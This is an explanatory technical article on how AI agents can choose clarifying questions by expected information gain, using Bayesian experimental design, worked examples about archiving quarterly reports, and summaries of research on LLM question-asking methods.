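# Choosing clarifying questions by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty about what the user means

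## An ambiguous request as a set of possible meanings

A clarifying question is one that an assistant asks before acting on a request, to find out what the user means. AI agents (programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks such as sorting files or writing code) often have reason to ask such questions, because people leave out whatever seems obvious to them. The agent can guess and risk doing the wrong thing, or it can ask and take up the user's time. If it asks, it also has to choose what to ask, and some questions resolve far more of the ambiguity than others.

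One family of methods calculates which clarifying question to ask. The agent lists the possible meanings of the user's request, predicts how a user with each meaning would answer each candidate question, and asks the question whose answer should narrow the list most. The calculation comes from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing which experiment to run. A language model supplies the list, the questions and the predicted answers.

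### Four readings of one request

Suppose an office worker types "Archive last quarter's reports" to an agent that has access to the company's files. It is May, and the company's fiscal year starts in February. The last calendar quarter ran from January to March, while the last fiscal quarter ran from February to April, so the two cover different reports. "Archive" is no clearer. It could mean moving the files into an archive folder, or copying them there and leaving the originals in place. That makes four things the worker may have meant:

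| Which quarter | What happens to the files | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Move | 0.4 |
| Calendar | Copy | 0.3 |
| Fiscal | Move | 0.2 |
| Fiscal | Copy | 0.1 |

Each row is an interpretation, which some papers call an intent, and the four rows together are the interpretation set. The number at the end of each row is its weight, the probability that the agent gives to that interpretation. These weights are invented for an agent that thinks people in offices usually mean calendar quarters (0.7 in total) and want files moved somewhat more often than copied (0.6 against 0.4). If the weights are right, an agent that acts on the top row without asking will be wrong about six times in ten.

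A weight of 0.4 describes the agent's uncertainty, not randomness in the worker's wishes, since the worker presumably knows what they want. *Information Theory for Intelligent People* (DeDeo, 2017) makes the same point about a guessing game between an adult and a child, where the adult has a definite thing in mind and the probabilities describe the child's state of knowledge. Philosophers call a probability of this kind a degree of belief, or credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the standard requirement is that credences in a set of possibilities are never negative and sum to 1. This presupposes that the possibilities exclude one another and that one of them is true. The four rows meet that condition only if the worker meant one of the four.

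### How an answer changes the weights

Suppose the agent asks "Calendar quarter or fiscal quarter?" and the worker replies "fiscal". The probabilities of the two calendar interpretations drop to zero, and the agent scales up the other two until they sum to 1 again, so 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.67 and 0.33. Moving the fiscal quarter's reports is still twice as probable as copying them, because "fiscal" fits both interpretations equally well.

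Many answers do not rule anything out so cleanly. Suppose the agent asks instead, "Will people still need to open these reports from the shared folder?" A worker who wants copies would nearly always say yes. One who wants the files moved would usually say no, but might say yes without having thought about what moving does. Bayes' rule handles this case. The agent multiplies each weight by the probability of the answer under that interpretation, then divides by the total:

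new weight of *i* = weight of *i* × P(answer | *i*) ÷ (sum of the same product over all interpretations)

With a 0.9 chance of "yes" from a user who wants copies and 0.2 from one who wants the files moved, a "yes" has this effect:

| Interpretation | Weight before | Chance of "yes" | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, move | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Calendar, copy | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
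| Fiscal, move | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Fiscal, copy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The products sum to 0.48, which was the probability of "yes" before the user answered. Calendar-and-copy is now the most probable meaning, though no meaning's probability has fallen to zero. The rule that drops the meanings an answer excludes and rescales the rest is the special case in which every probability in the third column is 0 or 1.

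*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) states the rule for a whole conversation. The agent starts from a prior, its belief before the user has typed anything, and multiplies it by one such factor for each message from the user, including the opening request. So the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 already include the evidence that the worker chose "archive" rather than "back up" or "clear out".

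### Measuring the uncertainty that remains

To compare questions, the agent needs a single number for how uncertain it is. The usual choice is entropy, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, made the basis of information theory. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The formula is

H = −Σ *w* log₂ *w*

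where the sum runs over the weights *w*. For the archive request the four terms are 0.529, 0.521, 0.464 and 0.332, and the entropy comes to 1.85 bits. Four equal weights would give 2 bits, the most that four interpretations can have, and a single interpretation with weight 1 would give zero. The answer "fiscal" brings the entropy down to 0.92 bits. The "yes" about the shared folder brings it down only to 1.65.

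DeDeo explains what bits mean through the game of Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose the thing is a car half the time, a bird a quarter of the time and a tree a quarter of the time. The best plan is to ask about the car first and then, if necessary, about the bird. This takes 1.5 questions on average, and the entropy is also 1.5 bits. In general, the entropy is equal to or slightly less than the average number of questions the best plan takes.

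For the archive request, the entropy of 1.85 is slightly below 1.9, the lowest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the meaning. The agent could ask "Calendar quarter?" and then "Move the files?", which always takes two questions. Or it could go down the table, first asking "Do you want the calendar quarter's reports moved?", then asking about the second row if the answer is no, and about the third if the answer is no again. This second plan takes one question 40% of the time, two 30% of the time and three the other 30%, for an average of 1.9.

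### From experiments to questions

Statisticians were using entropy to choose experiments long before language models could question users. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built on Shannon's work to measure how much the person running an experiment learns from it, given what they believed beforehand. Lindley stated that the measure suits experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. An office worker who wants reports archived may not be in that situation, since they care about where the files end up.

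David MacKay brought the idea into machine learning in 1992 with *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, which is about choosing the measurements that a learning system should find most informative. The paper gives three criteria, each for a different thing the learner might want information about. All three assume that the true hypothesis is among those under consideration, which MacKay thought might be their main weakness.

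The modern version has a small number of parts, which Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, lay out in general form. There is an unknown quantity and a prior over it. There is a design, meaning whatever the experimenter can control, and an outcome that nobody knows until the experiment has run. And there is a simulator, which gives the probability of each outcome for each possible value of the unknown. The experimenter wants the design with the highest expected information gain, the average fall in entropy that its outcome should bring. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, carry this over to language models by treating a question as the experiment and the user's answer as its outcome. In the archive example the parts line up as follows:

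| Experimental design | Clarifying a request | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown quantity | What the user means | One of the four interpretations |
| Prior | Weights before the answer | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Design | The question | "Calendar quarter or fiscal quarter?" |
| Outcome | The answer | "Fiscal" |
| Simulator | Answer model | A language model playing a worker who wants the fiscal quarter's reports copied |

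The answer model in the last row predicts how a user with a given interpretation would answer a given question. It is usually a prompted language model.

Rainforth and colleagues note that experimenters usually do better to choose each design after seeing the earlier outcomes than to fix all their designs in advance, as in a questionnaire. A conversation allows each question to be chosen this way. Historically, the obstacle was computing time, especially when the next decision had to come quickly.

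Most researchers who apply these ideas to language models test them on the game Twenty Questions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, call it a clear and easily analysed case because it isolates a model's ability to notice what it does not know and ask accordingly. They describe a game as a set of possibilities that shrinks with each answer, and they treat medical diagnosis the same way, with diseases in place of objects. The game is also convenient because it has one right answer, which the experimenter knows, and replies are short. With a real request, the worker may never have noticed that "last quarter" has two meanings, in which case there is no settled intention for the agent to discover until the question makes the worker form one.

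### The loop

The methods differ in many details, but they share a cycle, which the agent goes through once for every question it asks:

1. List interpretations of the request that fit everything the user has typed so far.
2. Propose several candidate questions.
3. For each candidate, simulate the answer that a user with each interpretation would give.
4. Score each candidate by its expected information gain.
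5. Ask the user the question with the best score.
6. Update the weights, or the list itself, with the user's real answer.

In experiments with the game, Kobalczyk and colleagues had the model list 20 animals and propose 5 questions at each turn, so choosing one question to ask took 100 simulated answers. They accept this much computation because they assume it matters little compared with the user's time. Researchers in experimental design have always made the same assumption when using computation to choose experiments.

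*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one turn of the cycle with a game about famous people. The guesser already knows that the person is male and was born in the 20th century. The model lists men who fit, including Barack Obama, Hugh Laurie and Elvis Presley, and then proposes questions, such as "Was this person born in the 19th century?" Step 3 shows that this question is useless, because the simulated answer is "no" for every man on the list. "Is this person European?" splits the list fairly evenly, so the guesser asks that.

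The cycle has no built-in stopping point, so designers typically end it after a fixed number of questions or once the agent is confident enough in one interpretation. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave open both when to stop and how an agent should recognise that a request is ambiguous.

### Why not just tell the model to ask a good question?

The obvious alternative is to prompt a model directly, which takes much less computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) contains a prompt of this kind. The model is given the dialogue so far and must decide whether the agent needs to ask anything. If so, it should "Ask only one concise question about user intent", without repeating earlier questions or asking for data that the agent's tools can retrieve.

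A model that follows these reasonable instructions may well consider several interpretations before asking a question, but it doesn't have to write them down, and nobody compares its question with the alternatives. Kobalczyk and colleagues call this implicit reasoning about the question, as opposed to explicit reasoning over a list of possible solutions. Having the model propose five questions and pick the best one is still implicit in their sense, because the choice doesn't depend on a list of what the user might want.

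They favor the explicit route because they guess that language models are better at producing possible solutions than at producing a question that distinguishes between those solutions. Training text contains many solutions to problems but, they suspect, few clarifying questions. If they are right, it helps to have the model generate several solutions and then compare them by calculation. The advantage shrinks if the model already writes good questions or lists interpretations badly.

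Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications at higher reasoning effort. This result concerns whether an agent asks at all, rather than which question it picks, but it suggests that giving a model longer to think won't necessarily lead it to resolve ambiguity by consulting the user.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

An agent can be unsure what to do for reasons unrelated to the user's wording. For example, it may not know that the company's fiscal year starts in February. It can find this in the finance department's calendar, so it doesn't need to ask the user.

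Kobalczyk and colleagues formally distinguish ambiguity from model uncertainty. They define a request as ambiguous if the solutions that satisfy its stated requirements include every solution the person would accept and at least one the person would not. For example, moving the files and copying them both satisfy "archive", but the worker would accept only one of them, so the request is ambiguous. This definition doesn't refer to any model, whereas model uncertainty is how much a model's own outputs vary when it attempts the task.

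A model can be uncertain about its answer without the request being ambiguous, and the reverse is also possible. It may give ten different answers to a clear request because the task is too hard for it or because it makes things up. It may also move the calendar quarter's files in all ten attempts, showing no doubt, even though the request is ambiguous. Kobalczyk and colleagues see a risk of this second problem in the usual training on human preferences, which pulls a model towards what the average person wants. That suits an average worker, but if someone wanted copies of the fiscal quarter's reports, the model would move the wrong files without asking.

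The distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because the agent's list of interpretations is supposed to exclude the model's errors, but the same model generates the list. Kobalczyk and colleagues filter the list by discarding any sampled solution that breaks a stated requirement. When the task is to write a program, they can do this almost without error by running each candidate against the tests it has to pass. No such test exists for a request like "Archive last quarter's reports", so the model has to judge whether each interpretation fits the words.

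## How a question is scored

An agent has to score a question before it hears the answer. If it asks the office worker "Calendar or fiscal?" and hears "fiscal", its uncertainty about the archive request falls from 1.85 bits to 0.92, but "fiscal" is the less likely reply. So the agent works out how much entropy each possible answer would leave, averages those figures using the answers' probabilities, and subtracts the average from the entropy it has now:

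EIG = H(weights now) − Σ P(answer) × H(weights after that answer)

The sum runs over the possible answers. The result is the question's expected information gain, or EIG, in bits. Assuming for now that workers always answer correctly, two questions about the archive request compare like this:

| Question | Answer | Probability | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar or fiscal? | Calendar | 0.7 | 0.99 |
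| | Fiscal | 0.3 | 0.92 |
| Move or copy? | Move | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| | Copy | 0.4 | 0.81 |

The first question leaves 0.97 bits on average and so scores 0.88. The second leaves 0.88 and scores 0.97, so the agent asks "Move or copy?" first. (The two numbers trade places because the two ambiguities are almost independent. What one question leaves open is nearly all that the other would settle.)

A single answer can make the agent less certain than before. Suppose it is 90% sure that the worker wants the files moved rather than copied, which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty. It then hears a reply that is nine times as likely from someone who wants them copied as from someone who wants them moved. The odds are now even, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. But averaged over all the answers, entropy can't go up, so the lowest possible score is zero.

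### The same score from the answers' side

The formula above requires calculating a new set of weights for every possible answer to every candidate question. A second formula gives the same number without them. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used it in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* to choose which data points a learning system should ask about.

To derive it, take the agent's uncertainty about two things together: what the worker means and what the worker will reply. The total can be added up in either order. Starting with the meaning, it is the entropy of the weights plus whatever doubt about the reply would remain if the agent knew the meaning. Starting with the reply, it is the entropy of the reply plus whatever doubt about the meaning would remain after hearing it. Both routes give the same total:

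H(weights now) + average answer noise = answer entropy + average entropy left

Answer entropy is how uncertain the agent is about which answer it will get. Answer noise is how uncertain the answer would still be if the agent knew the interpretation, and the average uses the interpretations' weights. Moving one term to each side gives

EIG = answer entropy − average answer noise

"Will people still need to open these reports from the shared folder?" is a good test case because its answers are noisy. A worker who wants copies says "yes" with probability 0.9, which gives 0.47 bits of noise. One who wants the files moved says "yes" with probability 0.2, which gives 0.72 bits. Weighted by the probabilities of the two meanings, 0.4 and 0.6, the noise averages 0.62 bits. The overall chance of "yes" is 0.48, so the answer entropy is almost exactly 1 bit, and subtracting the noise gives a score of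 0.38 bits. Measuring the drop in uncertainty about the meaning gives the same score. That uncertainty is 1.85 bits before the question, 1.65 after a "yes" and 1.30 after a "no". The average after an answer is 1.47 bits, which is 0.38 less than 1.85.

Houlsby and colleagues preferred the second formula mostly because it is easier to compute. Their problem had infinitely many hypotheses, each a function, but only two possible answers, both class labels, so the entropy of the answers was easy to calculate. The first formula would also have required updating the beliefs for each possible answer to each candidate question, while the second needs only the current beliefs. They also pointed out that a question scores well under this formula when the agent can't tell which answer is coming but each hypothesis, taken alone, confidently predicts its own answer. The hypotheses then disagree about the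 answer, so they named their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement.

Questions to users also pair complex interpretations with simple answers. In one of Choudhury and colleagues' tests, an interpretation was a paragraph about a person's taste in films, and the answer was one of five letters.

The two formulas agree only if both use the same joint distribution over interpretations and answers. A language model generally implies one distribution when it generates an interpretation and then a fitting answer, and a different one when it generates the answer first. The designer therefore has to choose one order and derive the other probabilities from it. Choudhury and colleagues have the model predict answers from interpretations. They also built the reverse version, which took more than 41 hours on a set of 100 guessing games that the first version finished in about two and a half.

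### When every interpretation has exactly one answer

If the interpretation determines the answer, there is no noise to subtract, so the score is the entropy of the answer. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) uses this step in a proof about how language models respond to ambiguous inputs. When each interpretation leads to one response, the average entropy of the response given the interpretation is zero.

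Kobalczyk and colleagues build their method on this case. They assume that the user always answers truthfully and that each possible solution fits only one answer to a given question. A question then partitions the interpretations into groups that don't overlap, one per answer, and its score is the entropy of the split. "Calendar or fiscal?" splits the weight 0.7 to 0.3, which gives 0.88 bits. "Move or copy?" splits it 0.6 to 0.4, which gives 0.97 bits. These scores match the table, but calculating them this way doesn't require working out the uncertainty left after each answer.

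They also treat all the solutions on the list as equally likely. With that assumption, the average entropy left after a question depends only on the sizes of the groups:

average entropy left = Σ (group size ÷ list size) × log₂(group size)

When all interpretations are equally likely, a question with a fixed number of answers gains the most information if it splits them into equal groups, so the best yes-or-no question cuts the list in half. On a list of 20 animals, a 10–10 split gains 1 bit, a 15–5 split gains 0.81, and a question that singles out one animal gains only 0.29. In the archive request, both questions divide the four interpretations two and two, so with equal weights both would score 1 bit. The agent prefers "Move or copy?" only because the weights are unequal.

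A question with more possible answers can gain more. If *n* answers divide the list equally, the gain is log₂ *n*, as here for the 20 animals:

| Answers | Animals per answer | Entropy left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3.32 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.32 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 4.32 |

The text of Kobalczyk and colleagues' paper mistakenly makes the maximum gain proportional to log(|H|/*n*), where |H| is the length of the list. That is the remaining entropy, shown in the third column, and it shrinks as *n* grows. The maximum gain is log *n*, so their conclusion that more answers can bring more information is still right. Their algorithm correctly scores a question by the entropy of its split, but the printed listing divides each count by the number of distinct answers instead of the number of sampled solutions.

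Taken literally, the result implies that one should read the whole list to the user and ask which item they meant. Kobalczyk and colleagues reject this because the question is unnatural and makes the user examine every item. They prefer a question with a few possible answers that divide the list evenly, as a compromise between information and mental effort. That seems right for 20 animals, but less obviously so for the archive request, where a menu of four short options would provide 1.85 bits and settle everything at once, while the alternative is two questions in a row.

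EIG does not include the user's effort. Kobalczyk and colleagues allow for it by subtracting a penalty from each question's score, and they suggest that the penalty could grow with the length of the question or of the expected answer. In their experiments they kept it constant, so it did not affect which question was chosen. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that EIG equals the value of information, meaning the expected improvement in the final result, only if questions carry no penalty and the result is measured by the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to the true intent.

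### When users misread the question

In practice, an answer may not match what the worker wants. Some workers who want copies will reply "move" to "Move or copy?", because to them either word means putting the files in the archive. Suppose one worker in five gives the wrong answer, whether they want the files moved or copied. The chance of hearing "move" is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the answer entropy is 0.99 bits, slightly higher than before. But each worker's answer now carries 0.72 bits of noise, so the score falls from 0.97 to 0.27. If nobody misreads "Calendar or fiscal?", that question still scores 0.88, which is now much the higher score.

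An error rate of about 1.2%, far below one in five, is enough to drop "Move or copy?" from first place. The wording of a question therefore matters as well as its subject. "Should the originals stay where they are?" divides the interpretations in the same way, and if people misread it only one time in a hundred, it scores 0.89 and ranks first. A method based only on the partition would give both wordings the same score.

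Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, give the general formula for yes-or-no questions. They studied a version of the board game Battleship in which one player asks about hidden ships and a partner who can see the board answers. If the true answer is "yes" with probability *p*, and the partner gives the wrong answer with probability *ε*, then

EIG = h(*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*p*) − h(*ε*)

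where h(*x*) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities *x* and 1 − *x*. Setting *p* to 0.6 and *ε* to 0.2 gives the 0.27 bits above. Noise also puts a ceiling on every question. With an error rate of 10%, which Grand and colleagues set to match the accuracy of the model that answered, even a perfectly even question gains no more than 0.53 bits.

People make such errors even when they can see the right answer. In games between human players, the partners answered 92.5% of 931 questions correctly, excluding questions whose answers the researchers' own annotators disagreed about. At that error rate, "Move or copy?" would score 0.59. It is unknown how well that error rate applies to office requests. A worker knows their own wishes better than a player reads a grid, but may never have thought about the difference between moving and copying.

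Grand and colleagues used one error rate for every question. This lowers all the scores but doesn't change their order, since the question with the most evenly split answers still scores highest. If both archive questions had an error rate of one in five, "Move or copy?" would still score higher, 0.27 to 0.24. Houlsby and colleagues made the same point about an older method, maximum entropy sampling, which drops the noise term and picks the measurement with the most uncertain outcome. That is harmless when every measurement is equally noisy, as in the problems its inventors had in mind. When noise varies, the method keeps picking the noisiest measurements, because it doesn't separate uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty that would remain whatever the learner knew.

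### Uncertain answers that teach nothing

The extreme case is a question unrelated to the task. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of an agent that is meant to learn someone's taste in films but asks about ice cream. The agent can't predict the answer, so the answer entropy is high. But the answer would be just as hard to predict if the agent had complete information about the person's taste in films, so the noise equals the answer entropy and the gain is zero.

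The archive agent could make this mistake with "Shall I email you when it's done?" Suppose half of all workers would say yes, whichever of the four things they meant. The answer entropy is then a full bit, more than for either of the sensible questions, and the noise is also a full bit. An agent that ranked questions by answer entropy would ask this one first. The answer may be useful, but it has no bearing on which files go where. The question about the shared folder is a milder case. It has almost a full bit of answer entropy but is worth only 0.38 bits.

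Choudhury and colleagues list five earlier methods for language models, including Kobalczyk and colleagues', that treat the answer as fixed once the interpretation is known, and so in effect score questions by answer entropy. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people answer wrongly or say "I don't know", but leave such replies out of their model for simplicity. They mention that one could penalise questions whose answers would stay uncertain. The assumption is close to true for half of their work, where the task is to write a program and the "question" is what the program should return for some input, because running each candidate program gives its answer with practically no noise. It fails when the question asks a person about their wishes.

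### The BED-LLM estimator

Choudhury and colleagues keep the noise term. Their method, BED-LLM, starts from a list of *N* interpretations, all with equal weight, and a question with a short list of possible answers. For interpretation number *n*, the language model supplies pₙ(*y*), the probability that a user with that interpretation would give answer *y*, read where possible from the probabilities the model assigns to its next word. The estimate has two lines:

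EIG ≈ (1/*N*) Σₙ Σ_y pₙ(*y*) log pₙ(*y*)

− Σ_y p̂(*y*) log p̂(*y*)

The first line is minus the average answer noise. For each interpretation, the inner sum is minus the entropy of the predicted answer, and the outer sum averages this over the list. The second line is the answer entropy. It uses p̂(*y*), the average of the *N* predictions for answer *y*, which is the probability the agent gives that answer when it doesn't know the interpretation.

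For the shared-folder question, the model would put the chance of a "yes" at 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 under the four interpretations. These average 0.55, so the second line comes to 0.99 bits. The four noise values average 0.60, and the score is 0.40. The earlier figure was 0.38 because the estimator gives the four interpretations equal weight. The estimator is easy to extend to unequal weights. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), which covers questions to an expert about cause and effect, multiplies each hypothesis's noise by its weight instead of dividing by *N* as the BED-LLM version does.

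For the game about famous people, where the guesser is looking for a man born in the 20th century, Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the score with invented numbers for five questions:

| Question | Answer entropy | Average noise | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Was this person born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
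| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The guesser can predict the answers to the first two questions. Few of the men are artists, so the artist question has low answer entropy, and most of that entropy is noise, presumably because people disagree about who counts as an artist. The heavy-metal question has nearly as much answer entropy as the European one, but it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the person by almost nothing, since knowing that he is Barack Obama doesn't reveal which kind of metal he prefers. Ranking by answer entropy alone still puts the best of these five questions, the European one, first. Without the European question, it would rank the metal question above the artist question, even though the artist question is expected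 to reduce uncertainty fifteen times as much.

Choudhury and colleagues argue that dropping the noise term saves no computation, because the full score and answer entropy alone use the same probabilities. In the guessing games they aimed for 15 interpretations and 15 candidate questions per turn, which makes 225 predictions. Once the agent has those, the noise term takes only some extra arithmetic. With one mid-sized model, the 100 animal games took 2 hours 29 minutes with the full score, 2 hours 46 minutes with answer entropy alone, and 2 hours 31 minutes with a version that looked for the most even split. The agent also found the target more often with the full score than with answer entropy in every combination of model and category they tried.

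The argument depends on access to the model's probabilities. If a provider returns only text, the agent has to estimate each pₙ by repeating the same query, so measuring noise takes many calls instead of the one needed when the agent assumes there is no noise.

Choudhury and colleagues advise against replacing p̂ with a simpler estimate, obtained by asking the model directly how a user would answer, without mentioning any interpretation. The answer entropy and the noise would then no longer describe the same beliefs, so their difference would not be an information gain and could even be negative. If the model, asked directly, were 95% sure of a "yes" to the shared-folder question, the answer entropy would be 0.29 bits, less than the noise of 0.60.

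*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) derived this estimator for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, before it was used with language models. The general method draws *N* simulated outcomes and, for each one, another *M* hypotheses to estimate how likely that outcome was overall, so it needs *N* × *M* samples. When all the outcomes can be listed, the same *N* hypotheses can be used for every outcome, and the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. This is one reason BED-LLM uses only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

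A short list of interpretations may be enough, since the agent only needs to know which question ranks first. Choudhury and colleagues took five candidate questions from the fifth turn of a game in which the hidden person was the actress Saoirse Ronan, and recomputed their scores with longer and longer lists. The scores kept shifting for a while, but with 10 interpretations the questions were already in the same order as with 85. This was only one turn of one game, however. A longer list does not correct errors in the predicted answers. If the model overestimates how sure users are of their replies, the noise term shrinks towards zero and the score approaches plain answer entropy.

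## Building the set of interpretations

A question's score depends on which interpretations are on the agent's list. Some guessing games use a closed set, where the player receives a complete list of the possible objects in advance. An agent that receives a typed request usually faces an open set, where no such list exists and the agent has to come up with the interpretations itself. It also has to decide what kind of thing an interpretation is, because this affects which questions look useful.

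### What an interpretation can be

The four archive interpretations are stated intents, or short descriptions of what the worker wants. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also write intents in plain language. Such descriptions are easy to write but can themselves be ambiguous. For example, "Move the calendar quarter's reports" doesn't specify whether drafts count as reports. If none of the four descriptions specifies this, the agent will never ask about it.

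Kobalczyk and colleagues list finished solutions instead, such as an animal in the guessing game or a complete program. A complete program specifies every detail, including many that the user doesn't care about. Choudhury and colleagues point out that there are many ways to code the same operation, so entropy over the code itself is a poor measure of uncertainty about what the user wants. They recommend using the code's output.

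Suppose a worker asks for a script that sorts reports by date, and the model writes 20 different programs. Twelve put the oldest report first and eight put the newest first. The entropy is 4.32 bits if each program counts as a separate interpretation, but 0.97 bits if programs with the same output are grouped together. The answer to "Oldest first or newest first?" settles everything the worker cares about, but an agent that counts each program separately would still calculate 3.35 bits of remaining uncertainty on average. It might then ask whether the script should use a loop or a built-in sorting function.

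Kobalczyk and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they ask what the program should return for some input, and programs that behave identically return the same output. But if every program has equal weight, a behaviour that the model has coded in twelve ways counts twelve times. Grouping programs by output would fix this, but the groups depend on which inputs the agent tries. For example, two scripts that sort reports by date can return the same output on every test, yet differ on an untested input where two reports have the same date.

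For film recommendations, Choudhury and colleagues use user profiles, each a paragraph about someone's taste. No profile on the list will match the user exactly, so the agent needs one that is close enough to predict the user's answers. Profiles also overlap, which conflicts with the requirement that interpretations exclude one another. For example, two profiles may both describe people who love historical dramas and differ only on horror.

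An intent can also have many parts. In one of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, an agent prepares meals for a user with a hidden set of preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk" or "serve beverages first". Ten yes-or-no preferences would give 1,024 combinations, far too many to list, so the researchers tried splitting the intent into parts and updating the agent's beliefs about each part separately. This helped substantially, although listing whole preference sets also worked well when the model had examples of other users' preferences.

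The archive request splits in the same way. The agent could store 0.7 for "calendar" and 0.6 for "move" and multiply when it needs a combination. This gives weights of 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12 instead of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The error is small here, but it would be larger if, for example, only accountants meant the fiscal quarter and they nearly always wanted copies.

### Using a tool's parameters

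Agents usually act through tools, which are functions with named parameters, and these parameters can supply the set of interpretations. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to call "Alex from work". The contact list has two people called Alex, but only one has a work number. An agent that checks the contacts doesn't need to ask which Alex the user means, though one that considers only the wording may ask anyway. The user also wants to text Maya, who has a home number and a work number. An agent that ignores the contacts may use the default number without noticing that there was a choice.

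In their method, a language model proposes one or more tool calls, fills in the parameters it can, and marks the others as unknown. Each parameter has a domain, the set of values it can take. The agent then calculates how certain each call is by multiplying one factor per parameter:

- 1 if the model has filled in a value
- 1 ÷ (number of possible values) if the value is unknown and the domain is finite
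- 0.0001 if the value is unknown and the domain is unlimited, as with free text

Suppose the archive tool has one parameter for the type of quarter and another for moving or copying, each with two possible values. With both unknown, the certainty is ½ × ½ = 0.25. The answer "fiscal" leaves one possible value for the first parameter and raises the certainty to 0.5, and "copy" then raises it to 1. The agent calls the tool once the certainty passes a threshold, or earlier if no remaining question is worth asking.

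This representation is compact. Three parameters with 20 possible values each allow 8,000 combinations, but the agent only has to store three domains. It also includes every value in each domain, whereas a model listing possible meanings might omit some. However, it can't include a meaning that no parameter expresses.

The method treats every value in a domain as equally likely, so it doesn't account for most people in offices meaning calendar quarters. The resulting number also measures how complete a call is, not how likely the user is to want it. A fully specified call to the wrong tool gets 1, while a call to the right tool with one choice between two values still open gets 0.5.

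A more serious weakness is that the model decides which parameters are unknown. If it fills in "calendar" because that is the usual meaning, the factor is 1 and the agent has no reason to ask. Suri and colleagues argue that their approach cleanly separates uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's own uncertainty, but this is true only of the counting, which starts from the model's judgement of what the user has specified.

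They compared the method with their own version of Kobalczyk and colleagues', which samples whole solutions, and with simpler agents. These are the results for ambiguous requests with GPT-4o:

| Method | Tool calls with correct parameters | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent that can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Sampled solutions | 45.6% | 3.42 |
| Plain agent with parameter details in its prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 |
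| Scored parameters | 59.7% | 1.39 |

Most of the gain in accuracy over sampled solutions doesn't require scoring, since an agent that just had the parameter details in its prompt was ten points ahead. Only the full method, which also penalises repeat questions about a parameter, reduced the number of questions.

### Getting a varied list from a model

When no tool definition supplies the possible interpretations, the simplest approach is to ask a model repeatedly for a single interpretation. Choudhury and colleagues did this 200 times after the first two questions of a game about famous people. The replies were concentrated on a few names, especially Vincent van Gogh, even though the prompt had told the model to brainstorm a diverse pool of people internally and avoid the most famous ones.

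Asking for the whole list in one request works better than asking for each name separately, because the model has the earlier names in its context and can avoid repeating them. Choudhury and colleagues prompt the model to find features that the clues leave open and to vary those features across the list. For the archive request, those features would be the type of quarter and what happens to the originals.

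They also raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often. They used 1.3 for the guessing games but 1 for the film profiles, to keep the longer texts coherent. If too few names passed a check against the user's earlier answers, they asked for more, up to three rounds in total, with the names they already had still in view. Some models benefited more from a higher temperature and others from extra rounds, so probably no single setting is best for every model.

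Another option is to pool lists from several models, in the hope that they tend to produce different interpretations. Kobalczyk and colleagues, Choudhury and colleagues, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues all generate the list with one model at a time, so their results don't show whether pooling helps. If the models were trained on much the same text, they may all list van Gogh first.

Kobalczyk and colleagues measured the effect of asking for diversity. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo list animals during the game, with and without an instruction to produce a "carefully selected, diverse, and representative set". They then took 330 different questions from earlier games, calculated how much information each would be expected to give about an animal from the list, and averaged the results:

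| Animals on the list | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

(The paper doesn't give the unit. The most a yes-or-no question can score is 1 in bits, or 0.69 with natural logarithms.)

A list of ten kinds of cat would score badly on this measure, because most questions would have the same answer for all ten. The instruction helps most with short lists and makes little difference by 30 animals, perhaps because a model listing that many has to go beyond its most common answers anyway.

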